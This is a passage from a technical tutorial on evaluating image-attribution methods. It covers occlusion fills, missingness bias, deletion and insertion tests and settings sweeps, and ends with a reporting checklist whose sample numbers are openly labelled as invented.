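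When a mask follows an object's shape, filling it with a plain colour leaves the object's outline visible. To measure the effect on classification, Agarwal and Nguyen masked the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, filled the masked area in four ways and ran the classifier Inception-v3 on the results.

| Content inside the outline | Photographs still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| The original bird | 92.3% |
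| Blurred bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Realistic background from a generative network | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

With a grey fill, the classifier still named one bird in eight correctly, compared with one in a thousand for random guessing. The silhouette and the habitat must have been enough. A square window hides the silhouette better but also hides some of the background.

Agarwal and Nguyen treat lower accuracy as a sign of more thorough removal. By that standard, noise is the best fill. But noise may also have made the rest of the photograph harder to classify, so the lower accuracy, like the drop in score, could reflect both the missing content and the fill's effect on what remains.

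### Blur

A blurred fill avoids a hard edge around the region. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, prefer it to plain colours and noise because sharp contrasts can trigger strange behaviour in a network. Their method searches for the smallest mask that lowers the score when the fill replaces the masked content. With a plain colour, one search left a pole in the picture untouched and put sharp marks in the sky instead. Ordinary occlusion is less prone to this problem because it tries fixed positions instead of searching for the patterns that disturb the network most.

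Blurring a region may not remove the evidence in it. How much remains depends on the radius σ, as it does for a blurred baseline. Fong and Vedaldi use σ = 10, but when Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 whole photographs with that radius, the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32. A blurred window would therefore understate the importance of many objects. Brocki and Chung increased σ until accuracy on wholly blurred photographs fell to zero, and settled on 14. This is a sensible way to set the radius, as long as the user repeats it for each network.

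The radius σ alone doesn't specify a Gaussian blur, because software cuts off the curve at some distance from its centre. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) report σ = 10 with a kernel 21 pixels wide. That kernel stops one σ from the centre, so its standard deviation is only about 5.5 pixels. The researchers could still roughly identify the subjects of fully blurred images by eye.

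The blur radius can also affect how similar the evidence used by two networks seems to be. Bansal and colleagues ran Meaningful Perturbation with radii of 5, 10 and 30 on the ordinary and robust versions of ResNet-50 from their window-size tests. As the radius grew, the maps for the ordinary network became noisier and sparser, while those for the robust network became smoother and more concentrated.

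Bansal and colleagues don't explain the opposite trends. Perhaps a stronger blur gives the search more contrast to use, so it can fool the ordinary network with a few scattered marks but has to remove the object to affect the robust one. The two photographs they display are the ones on which the networks differed most, so typical differences are smaller. The average insertion score also varied 16.6 times as much with the radius as with the random seed.

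### Noise

A user can replace the covered pixels with noise or add noise to them. Replacing them removes the original completely, whatever the noise level, though a low level gives an almost plain patch and a high level gives a conspicuously speckled one. When the user adds noise instead, the level determines how much of the original survives.

Added noise hides fine detail much better than it hides large shapes. Suppose an object is 0.1 brighter than its background and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. A single pixel then reveals almost nothing about the object, but a network that averages over 10 by 10 pixels reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.2 / 10 = 0.02, which makes the object clearly visible again.

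One variant of random fill draws each replacement pixel from the colours in the image itself. *IBO* (2024), which studies fills for microscope images of tissue, describes this as more realistic than black or blur, though it still introduces artefacts. The fill preserves the proportions of the colours but scrambles their arrangement, so a network that relies on texture may still react to it. With any random fill, a single draw can give an unrepresentative score. Averaging the score over ten draws gives a steadier attribution but takes ten times as many runs.

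### Content drawn from the surroundings

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, replace the covered patch with several versions that would fit its surroundings. Their method, prediction difference analysis, asks what the network would predict if the patch were unknown. It averages the prediction over the possible contents of the patch, weighted by how likely each is given the rest of the image:

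p(class | rest) = Σ p(patch | rest) × p(class | patch, rest)

The sum is impossible to compute exactly for an image, so they approximate it:

1. They place a window of 10 by 10 pixels inside a larger square of 14 by 14.
2. They draw ten versions of the window from a normal distribution that describes how pixels in such squares vary together, given the 96 pixels around the window.
3. They run the network on each version and average the ten probabilities.
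4. They subtract the logarithm of the odds for this average from the logarithm of the odds for the original image, where the odds are p / (1 − p).
5. They repeat this at every position and give each pixel the average result of the windows that covered it.

The logarithm in step 4 keeps small changes visible when the network is confident. In base 2, a fall from 0.99 to 0.9 counts as 3.5, slightly more than the 3.2 for a fall from 0.9 to 0.5.

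They also tried patches taken from the same position in other photographs, without matching them to the surroundings. The resulting maps gave too much credit to pixels that can be predicted from their neighbours, for example in a picture of a saxophone. With fills that fit the surroundings, a region gets credit only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from nearby pixels.

Requiring the fill to match the rest of the input changes what the attribution means. Suppose a model's score is x₁, and in the data x₁ always equals x₂. At the input (1, 1), a fill of zero gives x₁ an attribution of 1 and x₂ an attribution of 0. A fill drawn to match the other feature restores the 1, so both get zero. The zero fill shows which feature the model uses, while the matching fill shows that neither feature adds information to the other. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree in general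 only when the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not.

The method is slow because it takes 215 × 215 × 10 = 462,250 runs of the network on a 224-pixel image. Zintgraf and colleagues needed 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network. Faster hardware has made this less of an obstacle, but the normal distribution is still a crude model of photographs. As *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) points out, it also depends only on the nearest pixels, although the same patch can mean different things in different scenes.

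### Generative inpainting

An inpainter is a generative network that fills a hole in an image with plausible content based on the rest of the image. Chang, Creager and colleagues compared two inpainters with the mean colour, blur, noise and a local average of the surrounding pixels in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018). They removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs, which should leave the subject recognisable, and filled the gaps with each method. The classifier's probability for the correct class stayed highest with the two inpainters. This suggests that inpainters disturb the classifier less, although they can also raise the probability by redrawing parts of the subject.

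Chang and colleagues then used each fill to search for the smallest region that preserves the prediction. The stronger inpainter left the smallest share of the map outside the object's bounding box. But when they drew boxes around the maps for 50,000 photographs, this inpainter had the highest localisation error of the six fills, 57.0%, compared with 53.1% for the mean colour and 46.7% for the local average. They argue that its maps mark only a few essential pixels, so a box around them is too small. That fits both results, but it also means the localisation test can't show which fill is better.

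In a simpler comparison, Agarwal and Nguyen used ordinary occlusion with a 29-pixel window and changed only the fill, from grey to the output of the DeepFill inpainter. The table gives the results for 2,000 object photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 scene photographs from Places365.

| Measure (lower is better) | Grey fill | Inpainting | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation error, ImageNet | 41.9% | 39.0% | 39.7% for a box around the whole image |
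| Deletion score, ImageNet | 0.200 | 0.177 | 0.208 for random maps |
| Deletion score, Places365 | 0.256 | 0.194 | 0.215 for random maps |

The deletion results are stronger evidence for inpainting than the localisation results. The deletion test sets pixels to zero, which gives no obvious advantage to maps made with realistic fills, yet inpainting did better on both datasets. On the scene photographs, grey occlusion did worse than random maps. Inpainting also improved localisation, but a box around the whole image did about as well. It made the maps more consistent across window sizes on two of three similarity measures.

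DeepFill took 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics card of the time. Filling in all 4,356 positions of a 29-pixel window with a stride of 3 therefore adds nearly 15 minutes. Chang and colleagues' search took about one minute per image because it tests many pixels at once.

Inpainters can also fail badly on tasks they weren't trained for. When Agarwal and Nguyen used DeepFill to fill in the background around a bird, with only the bird visible, it added feathers and beaks there. An inpainter is therefore a poor choice for the reverse test, which keeps one region and covers everything else.

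### Inpainting can restore the evidence

A realistic fill may put back what the user meant to remove. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) shows this with a photograph of three rose hips. Small traces of the fruit remained along the edge of the mask, and the inpainter used them to paint new rose hips. The classifier's confidence stayed high, which made the fruit look unimportant to the prediction.

The paper's remedy is to widen the mask before inpainting. With 8 extra pixels on every side, the traces disappeared, the inpainter painted background, and the confidence dropped sharply. The extra margin makes the attribution coarser, because a 29-pixel window becomes 45 pixels wide and covers 2.4 times the area.

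Widening the mask only deals with traces. If the window hides a dog's head and leaves its body in view, a good inpainter will paint a head, and better inpainters will do this more reliably. A low attribution for the head is still correct by Zintgraf and colleagues' reasoning, because the head adds little information if the body already implies it. This reasoning holds for a user who wants to know what information the head adds, but one who wants to know whether the network responds to heads has to cover the whole dog or use a plain fill. Restoration seems to be uncommon when the whole object is covered, since the classifier still recognised only 8.9% of the inpainted birds.

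### Missingness bias

A fill can also push predictions towards particular classes, which Jain and colleagues call missingness bias. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more patches, in random order or starting with the most or least relevant. By the time a quarter of each image was black, ResNet-50's predictions were largely unrelated to the photographs. When half was black, they were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which resemble the pattern of black squares. The predictions also changed quickly when the researchers blacked out the least relevant patches first, so lost information can't be the main reason.

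Filling the patches with the mean colour, a random colour or random pixels gave similar results, as did testing three other types of convolutional network. Blur reduced the bias but did not remove it, perhaps partly because it left some of the evidence visible. The bias was also smaller with very large patches, possibly because they add fewer edges. Blacking out a quarter of the image takes 49 patches of 16×16 pixels or four of 56×56 pixels, and the smaller patches have 3.5 times the total edge length.

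The bias affects attributions. Jain and colleagues computed LIME attributions with eight fill colours. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions agreed across colours hardly more than random rankings would. Agarwal and Nguyen found the same kind of bias with grey fills. Three classes, "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and the mushroom "hen-of-the-wood", accounted for 20.5% of the predictions on 100,000 partly covered images. With inpainting, the predictions were spread almost evenly across classes.

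### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

A vision transformer can process an image with patches left out, so the occluded region doesn't need a fill. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token and adds a code for the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the user can delete those of the occluded patches and pass on the rest with their position codes.

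Jain and colleagues did this with ViT-S, a transformer about the same size as ResNet-50. Its predictions mostly stayed the same even with large parts of the image missing, and when one changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. LIME attributions were also better than random rankings at identifying which patches the transformer needed, which was not true for ResNet-50.

The main comparison changes the network and the fill together, but Jain and colleagues also tested the transformer with blacked-out patches. The transformer still showed much less bias than ResNet-50. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the transformer itself, although dropping tokens reduced the bias further.

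Token dropping can only remove whole patches, which is another reason to align the window with patch boundaries. Dropping every patch that a 29-pixel window touches can remove a 48-pixel square.

Covering patches with black can also bias a transformer's predictions. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned the transformer ViT-B16 to find tumours in brain scans. Black patches over irrelevant areas changed its prediction from "tumor" to "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. The researchers also tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions, replacing words with a placeholder, and decision-tree models on medical tables. They found that the bias depended strongly on how much of the input was missing.

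They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete and on partly covered inputs:

bias = Σ q_c × ln(q_c / p_c)

Here p_c is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q_c is the same share for partly covered inputs. If a model calls half of the complete scans healthy but 80% of the covered ones, the bias is 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4) = 0.19. Some of this shift can be legitimate, because a scan whose tumour is hidden should look healthy. Sridhar and colleagues partly address this by showing that the shift persists when they avoid covering the central patches, where tumours are most likely.

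The decision-tree models can accept empty cells, but on two of the three tables, leaving cells empty caused more bias than filling them with column means.

### Training on masked inputs

Another remedy is to train the network on covered inputs. Jain and colleagues trained a second ResNet-50 on images with a random half of the patches blacked out. They could then remove many more patches before its predictions changed, and its LIME attributions were now better than random rankings at identifying the regions its predictions depended on. The same training made little difference to the transformer with dropped tokens. Training took about 20 hours on four graphics cards.

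However, the retrained network may rely on different evidence from the original, so its attributions can't simply stand in for the original's. Training on masked inputs is most convincing when developers do it from the start, so that the network they explain is also the one they use. The training masks should resemble those used in the later analysis, because training on small black patches may not prepare a network for large grey windows.

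Sridhar and colleagues propose a much cheaper correction called MCal, which leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only its logits z:

corrected logits = Wz + b

MCal fits the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected prediction for a partly covered input matches the original prediction for the complete one. For a model with four classes, this means fitting only 20 numbers. A separate correction for each fraction of missing input worked better than a single correction for all fractions. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did.

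The correction is trained to recover the original prediction even when the user has covered the evidence for it, so it could hide some real drops in the score. Users who try it should check that covering the whole object still lowers the score.

### Comparing two fills

No fill separates the two causes completely, so a user should run occlusion twice with the same window and stride but very different fills. Grey and black are too alike, because both add a plain patch with hard edges. Grey and inpainting are a better pair, because grey tends to exaggerate a region's importance and inpainting tends to understate it. A strong blur can replace inpainting if no inpainter is available.

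*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) applies the same idea to a whole study. It compares how people and vision-language models describe scenes from which objects have been removed. All 1,306 altered scenes were then recreated with an older inpainter that works on a different principle. The gap between people and models remained statistically significant, so the first inpainter was unlikely to have caused it.

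For a single photograph of a dog, the two maps might give these drops in probability:

| Covered region | Grey | Inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| One ear | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Lawn | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The head matters with both fills, so the user can keep that finding. The ear and the lawn matter only with grey, possibly for different reasons, and the inpainted pictures can help explain why. If the inpainter has drawn a new ear, widening the mask or covering both ears will show whether ears matter. If it has continued the lawn, the network may be reacting to the grey patch, or it may be using grass that is still visible elsewhere. Covering the whole lawn with each fill can help distinguish these. A region that matters only with inpainting is also worth checking, because the inpainter may have added an object that supports another class.

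## Testing the settings and reporting them

### A map that looks right

Judging attribution settings by eye compares the map with what a person would use to recognise the object, and the network may use something else. A map that highlights the bird in a photograph of a goldfinch can therefore look right even when the baseline or window was a poor choice.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses an altered version of the MNIST digits to demonstrate the problem. A patch in the top left corner of each image encodes the label y by its brightness, 255 × y / 9, which ranges from black (0) for a 0 to white (255) for a 9. A network trained on these images classified over 99% of them correctly. Expected gradients, with training images as baselines, produced a map that highlighted the corner, while an edge detector followed by blurring, which doesn't use the network, produced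 one that traced the digit. Removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on the corner, although most people would prefer the map that traced the digit.

The same images can also make a black baseline look better than it is. For a 0, the patch is black, so IG with a black baseline gives it no attribution. Only the strokes of the digit can receive attribution, so the map would look convincing but miss the feature the network uses.

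### Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion and insertion tests compare a map with the network's behaviour instead of with a person's expectations. A deletion test replaces the features with a fill in order of attribution. For n features, the deletion score is the average

(1/n) × [f(x with the top feature replaced) + f(x with the top two replaced) + … + f(x with all replaced)]

An insertion test starts with an input made entirely of fill and restores the features in the same order. A lower score is better for deletion and a higher score is better for insertion. Each step usually changes a group of pixels.

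Both tests need a fill value, and the choice of value can change which ranking does better. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂ has a score of 8 at the input (5, 1).

| Fill | Score after changing x₁ only | Score after changing x₂ only | Score after changing both | Feature to change first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the feature to 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | x₁ |
| Subtract 1 from the feature | 7 | 5 | 4 | x₂ |

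Setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by 5 points and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 3, so the best ranking puts x₁ first. Subtracting 1 from x₁ lowers the score by 1 point and subtracting 1 from x₂ lowers it by 3, so the best ranking puts x₂ first. These drops equal the IG attributions from the baselines (0, 0) and (4, 0), respectively. For a linear model, replacing a feature with its baseline value always lowers the score by exactly that feature's attribution. No ranking can therefore beat IG's in a deletion test that fills in IG's own baseline values, so such a test can't help a user choose between baselines.

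Something similar seems to happen in real networks. The deletion test in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* replaced deleted pixels with either the mean colour or a blur. It favoured training images and uniform noise as baselines, but a blurred baseline did about as well when the fill was also a blur. The article raises the possibility that uniform noise would gain in the same way from a noise fill, but doesn't test it. It also gave every baseline 500 samples, although constant baselines need fewer to converge, so the comparison doesn't show which baseline is best for a given amount of computation.

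When a test deletes single pixels, their neighbours still reveal most of what they contained. The article's other test avoids this weakness by deleting a box around each map's centre of mass, but it barely separated the baselines from random maps.

### Eleven fills and unstable rankings

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of the fill on a larger scale in *Back to the Baseline*. They ran more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and repeated the deletion test with 11 fills, including zero, the mean and median colours, a random colour, two kinds of noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled image frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed so much between fills that a researcher could favour a method by choosing a suitable fill. Deletion was equally unreliable for a vision transformer.

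Picard and colleagues argue that the instability is fundamental because it occurs even in linear models. If wᵢ is the coefficient of feature i, setting the feature to zero lowers the score by wᵢxᵢ, so the best order for zeroing features starts with the largest wᵢxᵢ. IG with a zero baseline, occlusion with a zero fill and the gradient multiplied by the input all rank features this way. RISE, which averages the score over many random masks, does too.

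Their other result concerns a fill that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature. They state that the best order then starts with the largest wᵢ, which is how the plain gradient and SmoothGrad rank features, but this has the wrong sign. The noise averages ½, so adding it changes the score by wᵢ/2 on average, which is an increase when wᵢ is positive. Perturbing the smallest coefficients first therefore gives the lowest deletion score, and the plain gradient's order is the worst one. In the example above, adding noise to x₁ raises the score from 8 to 8.5 on average, and adding it to x₂ raises it to 9.5. The statement is correct if the test subtracts the noise instead. The proof for the zero fill also omits a minus sign, but the resulting order is correct. The best order still depends on the fill after the correction, so the main argument holds.

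Insertion rankings for ResNet-50 were much more stable across the 11 fills. To explain this, Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each intermediate image was for the network, using the distance between the network's internal features for that image and for the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. An insertion test begins with an image made entirely of fill, so a method does well if the first pixels it restores quickly turn the image into something the network can handle. A method may do this well across different fills, but that wouldn't show that its attributions are accurate. On the vision transformer, insertion rankings depended more on the fill.

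The shape of the curves explains part of the contrast. A deletion curve is highest at the start, when the photograph is almost intact, so most of the area under it must come from nearly normal images. The 80% figure is a good reason to distrust stable insertion rankings, but it does little to support deletion.

### A fill made for one network

A good fill should remove information while keeping the image realistic for the network. Picard and colleagues measured removal by how far the logits fell. Among the usual fills, those that removed more information also produced more unusual images. Several of them weren't neutral, since ResNet-50 made confident predictions for images containing only the fill.

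Inpainting doesn't solve the problem. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a husky by the snow around it. An accurate attribution ranks the snow first, so the deletion test removes it, and the inpainter fills the gap with new snow. The network's score for "husky" stays high, which makes the accurate attribution look wrong. In another example, a random mask and a structured one led to nearly the same reconstructed picture, which would give both masks about the same deletion score.

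Their own fill is an image computed separately for each network. They fix the amplitude of each spatial frequency at its average over the dataset, then adjust the phases until the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer are as close to zero as possible. The last layer's output then depends almost entirely on its bias terms. The resulting images differed greatly between nine networks. For ResNet-50, the new fill gave a better balance between removal and realism than the usual fills.

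The researchers acknowledge that the search isn't guaranteed to find the best image. The constant terms in the last layer may favour some classes. More importantly, the search makes the complete image neutral, but a deletion test pastes pieces of it into a photograph, where they may not be neutral. A comparison between networks would also use a different fill for each one. A better balance between removal and realism is not yet evidence that the resulting rankings of attribution methods are more accurate.

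### Combining two removal orders

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) try to make the ranking depend less on the fill by changing how the test is scored. They remove the regions of an image twice, once starting with the most important and once with the least important. Removing the least important regions first produces the same images as an insertion test with the same fill, in reverse order. Their combined measure, the symmetric relevance gain, is therefore the insertion score minus the deletion score.

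Combining the deletion and insertion tests helps because the fill affects how well each one can separate good methods from bad ones. Suppose the score is a probability and removing regions in random order gives an average of 0.2. A perfect method can improve on the random deletion score by at most 0.2 and on the random insertion score by at most 0.8. With a gentler fill and a random average of 0.7, the limits are 0.7 and 0.3. They add up to 1 in both cases, so the combined measure has the same range for every fill.

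Blücher and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with 40 settings, combining five fills, four segment counts and two versions of ResNet-50. They ranked six attribution methods and a random order.

| Measure | Different rankings across the 40 settings |
|---|---|
| Most important first | 17 |
| Least important first | 23 |
| Combined | 7 |

With the combined measure, the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods low in the ranking. In related experiments, the random-order average varied most with the choice of fill, typically by 0.188, compared with 0.074 across numbers of segments, 0.055 across networks and 0.037 across segment shapes.

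They also measured the advantage of matching fills. They computed Shapley values, which average a region's effect over many combinations of the other regions being present or absent, and tested them with a simple inpainter as the fill. The combined score was 0.47 when the Shapley values used the same inpainter and 0.40 when they used the mean colour. Covering one region at a time scored 0.33 even with the matching fill, and IG with a baseline of zeros scored 0.23. In this test, matching the fill helped, but accounting for combinations of regions helped more. The IG result is weak evidence about IG in general, because they tried no other baseline.

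Picard and colleagues repeated the combined test with 12 attribution methods and 10 fills, and found its rankings as unstable as those from deletion and insertion alone. They suggest that the earlier study lacked fills that remove a lot of information. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the earlier fills used patches from other photographs and made the original prediction drop quickly. The number of methods may also matter, because seven entries can be ranked in 5,040 orders and 12 in about 479 million, so some change in the ranking is much more likely with 12. Rank correlations between fills would make the two studies easier to compare.

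The combined measure is probably a better summary than either test alone, but it still needs more than one fill. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses insertion minus deletion with two kinds of perturbation, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its measures over black, mean-colour and blurred fills. Averaging can hide that the better method changes with the fill, though. A method that scores 0.6 and 0.2 with two fills has the same average as one that scores 0.3 and 0.5. It is safer to report the results for each fill.

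### Planted features

A researcher who knows what the network relies on can test attributions without a deletion fill, as with the altered digits. According to Sarpong and Commey, Bastings and colleagues do this for text by inserting a shortcut, such as a word that predicts the label, into the training data. They verify that the trained model uses the shortcut, then check whether an attribution method ranks the word near the top.

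Users can compare settings with the same approach. They could add a small marker to most training images of one class, train the network, and confirm that removing the marker changes the prediction. They could then check whether the attributions highlight the marker under each candidate baseline or window. The marker should appear in several colours and sizes, because using only white markers would favour a black baseline, and using only 10-pixel markers would favour small windows.

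*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) offers a more natural-looking alternative, a dataset of computer-generated birds with removable parts. A researcher can create the same bird without its beak, instead of covering the beak with a grey square that could itself affect the network's output. The researcher can then compare the outputs for the two images and check whether the attribution for the beak agrees with the difference.

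These tests use a specially trained network and artificial data, so settings that find a compact marker may still miss evidence spread across an ordinary photograph. Planted features are therefore more useful for ruling out bad settings than for proving that good ones will work elsewhere.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to deal with out-of-distribution images. The test masks the highest-ranked features in every training and test image, trains a new network on the masked training images, and measures its accuracy on the masked test images. If accuracy drops much further than it does after masking random features, the highest-ranked features were important. Because the new network is trained on images that contain the fill, the drop is less likely to be caused by the fill alone.

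Correlated features can make this test misleading. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a dataset with two features that carry nearly the same information and a network that uses only one of them. A correct attribution gives that feature all the credit. After the test removes it, the retrained network learns from the other feature and stays accurate, so the correct attribution appears to have failed. Keeping only the top-ranked features and retraining has the same problem, because a network can learn the task from either feature.

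Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since comparing four baselines at five levels of removal requires 20 training runs before any repeats. Rong, Leemann and colleagues, in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, note the computation required and the conflicting rankings that different evaluation strategies produce. The retrained network can also learn to recognise a class from the outlines of the masks. Retraining is rarely worth the effort for someone explaining a single prediction.

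### Changing the class or the weights

A test that takes much less computation is to keep the image and settings the same and explain a different class. Kavak and Wachinger included this test in their benchmark. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, the maps for the two classes should differ. If they hardly differ, they may mostly reflect edges and contrast.

The choice of class matters. Much of the evidence for one breed of dog also supports another, so similar maps for two breeds may be correct. For a network with only two classes, the probabilities are p and 1 − p, so the second IG map is exactly the first with its signs reversed. If the user displays absolute values, the maps are identical, so the test is useless.

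The user can also recompute the map with random weights, as Shih and colleagues did. An attribution that stays the same doesn't depend on what the network has learned, but this doesn't always mean that the method has failed. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows another altered version of MNIST, in which noise scattered across each image encodes the label. Expected gradients produced similar maps for a network with over 99% accuracy and for one with random weights, and the method was working correctly in both cases. Such images are unusual, and on ordinary data an unchanged map is a good reason to look for a problem.

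### What a complete attribution cannot tell the user

Even with a well-chosen baseline, attributions may not answer questions about how a model responds to changes in one feature near the actual input, such as whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's chances. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that for such questions, the attribution alone cannot guarantee a better answer than random guessing if the method is complete and linear, as IG is. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

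Two models with one feature show why. Both have a score of 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x²

By completeness, the attribution is 1 in both cases. But at x = 1, f has slope 1 and g has slope −2, so a small increase in x raises f and lowers g. An attribution of zero also doesn't imply a slope of zero. The function h(x) = 4x² − 4x is 0 at both points, so its attribution is 0, but its slope at x = 1 is 4.

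The proof generalises this construction. It keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes it further away until the attribution takes any chosen value. This requires a baseline outside the neighbourhood of interest and a class of models flexible enough to change there without changing near the input, which neural networks usually are. Switching from a black baseline to a noise baseline therefore doesn't help. The theorem wouldn't apply to a baseline very close to the input, but IG would then be almost the same as the gradient multiplied by a small distance.

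Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight datasets. They varied one feature at a time, by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether attributions predicted the direction or size of the effect. IG was close to random guessing. On simple tabular datasets, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test changed single pixels, which hardly affect most predictions, so it is weaker evidence about the larger regions that people usually interpret.

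Because of the theorem, a user shouldn't read a positive IG attribution as "increasing this feature would increase the score", although the attribution itself isn't wrong. Occlusion calls for the same caution. The theorem doesn't cover it, since it isn't complete, but occlusion with a fill of zero gives the same numbers for f, g and h. To learn how changing a feature would affect the score, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing it and running the model many times. For the loan applicant, this means trying several higher incomes and recording the score for each.

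### Sweeping the settings

No single test can prove that a baseline or a window is right, so the most useful check on an individual explanation is to vary the settings and see which findings stay the same. For a 224-pixel photograph, a sweep might go as follows.

1. Fix the question, the class and the score before computing any maps. List only settings that suit the question. For IG these might be the mean colour, a blurred copy and 16 noise images. For occlusion they might be windows of 32, 48 and 64 pixels, each with two different fills.
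2. Measure the numerical error. Double the number of integration steps and repeat the noise baselines with new random draws. The agreement between these repeats shows how much variation to expect when the settings stay the same.
3. Put every map on the same grid. Adding up the attributions in squares of 16 pixels gives 196 cells. Comparing single pixels works badly because thousands of them have attributions near zero, and their order is mostly noise.
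4. Compare the rankings for each pair of settings, using both a rank correlation and the number of top cells they share.
5. Cover the cells that rank highly under every setting, all at once, and record the drop in the score. Compare it with the drop from covering the same number of random cells in a similar arrangement. Use at least two fills.

With 100 steps per baseline, the IG part of this sweep takes 1,800 gradients, not counting the repeats. With a stride of 16, the three windows have 169, 144 and 121 positions, so occlusion takes 868 model runs for two fills, plus one for the original photograph. This usually takes seconds or minutes, unless the inpainter is slow.

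Spearman's rank correlation is a convenient measure for step 4. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of cell i, and there are n cells without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Suppose that one baseline gives five regions the ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another gives them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The two baselines put different regions first despite this high correlation, so it helps to also count how many top-ranked cells the two rankings share. Two unrelated rankings of 196 cells would share about two of their top 20 by chance.

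No published threshold separates acceptable from poor agreement, so the repeats in step 2 are the best standard for comparison. If 18 of the top 20 cells stay the same with new noise draws but only nine do with a different baseline, the baseline has a real effect. For a set of photographs, the user should report the spread and the worst cases as well as the average, because Bansal and colleagues found that dataset averages can hide large changes in individual maps.

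Users should investigate a disagreement between attributions before counting it against a setting. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that both attributions explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their baselines and definitions of absence, and then measuring the error of each against a calculation that uses more compute. Two attributions really disagree only if all of these match. If the baselines differ, users should decide which comparison answers their question. Choosing the setting with the best deletion score would often just select the one that resembles the test's fill.

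### The reporting checklist

Readers of an attribution map need to know most of these choices. Sarpong and Commey suggest a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, though it isn't an established standard. It is useful here mainly because it lists the baseline, the meaning of absence and the numerical error separately, while many papers give only the name of the method.

Settings are easy to leave out. One of their own examples gives an insertion score of 0.74 for IG on ResNet-50, with a blurred baseline of σ = 30 and 200 steps, but doesn't state the fill used in the test. If the test started from a blurred image, as insertion tests often do, it would favour the blurred baseline. A report should state the fill for every test as well as for every attribution.

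The checklist also includes a measure of faithfulness. One measure it suggests, infidelity, needs an adjustment for IG. Infidelity compares the actual change in the score with a predicted change, found by multiplying each attribution by the change in its feature and adding the results. For x₁ + 3x₂ at (5, 1), subtracting 1 from both features lowers the score by 4. The gradients, 1 and 3, predict this correctly. The IG attributions from a zero baseline, 5 and 3, predict a drop of 8 because each is already multiplied by its feature's distance from the baseline. Dividing each attribution by that distance gives 1 and 3, which predict the correct drop.

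The sample below fills in all ten items for an imaginary photograph of a school bus on a snowy road. The numbers are invented to show the format.

| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and score | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Logit for "school bus", for one photograph. |
| 2. Features and display | Pixel attributions added up over colour channels and then over 196 cells of 16 by 16 pixels. Signs kept, no clipping. |
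| 3. Baseline | 16 images of Gaussian noise centred on mid-grey, drawn in ordinary pixel values and then preprocessed. The score is 14.2 for the photograph and 0.9 on average for the baselines. |
| 4. Meaning of absence | IG: replacement by noise. Occlusion: a 48-pixel window filled with the mean colour, then repeated with inpainting. |
| 5. Path and sampling | IG: straight line, 100 steps per baseline. Occlusion: stride of 16 pixels, 144 positions per fill. |
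| 6. Mathematical properties | IG attributions add up to the difference in score. Occlusion attributions do not. |
| 7. Numerical error | The IG attributions add up to 13.2, and the difference in score is 13.3. With 16 new noise images, 18 of the top 20 cells stay the same. Random seeds: 0 to 31. |
| 8. Sanity checks | With random weights, 3 of the top 20 cells stay the same (about 2 expected by chance). For the class "snowplow", 6 stay the same. |
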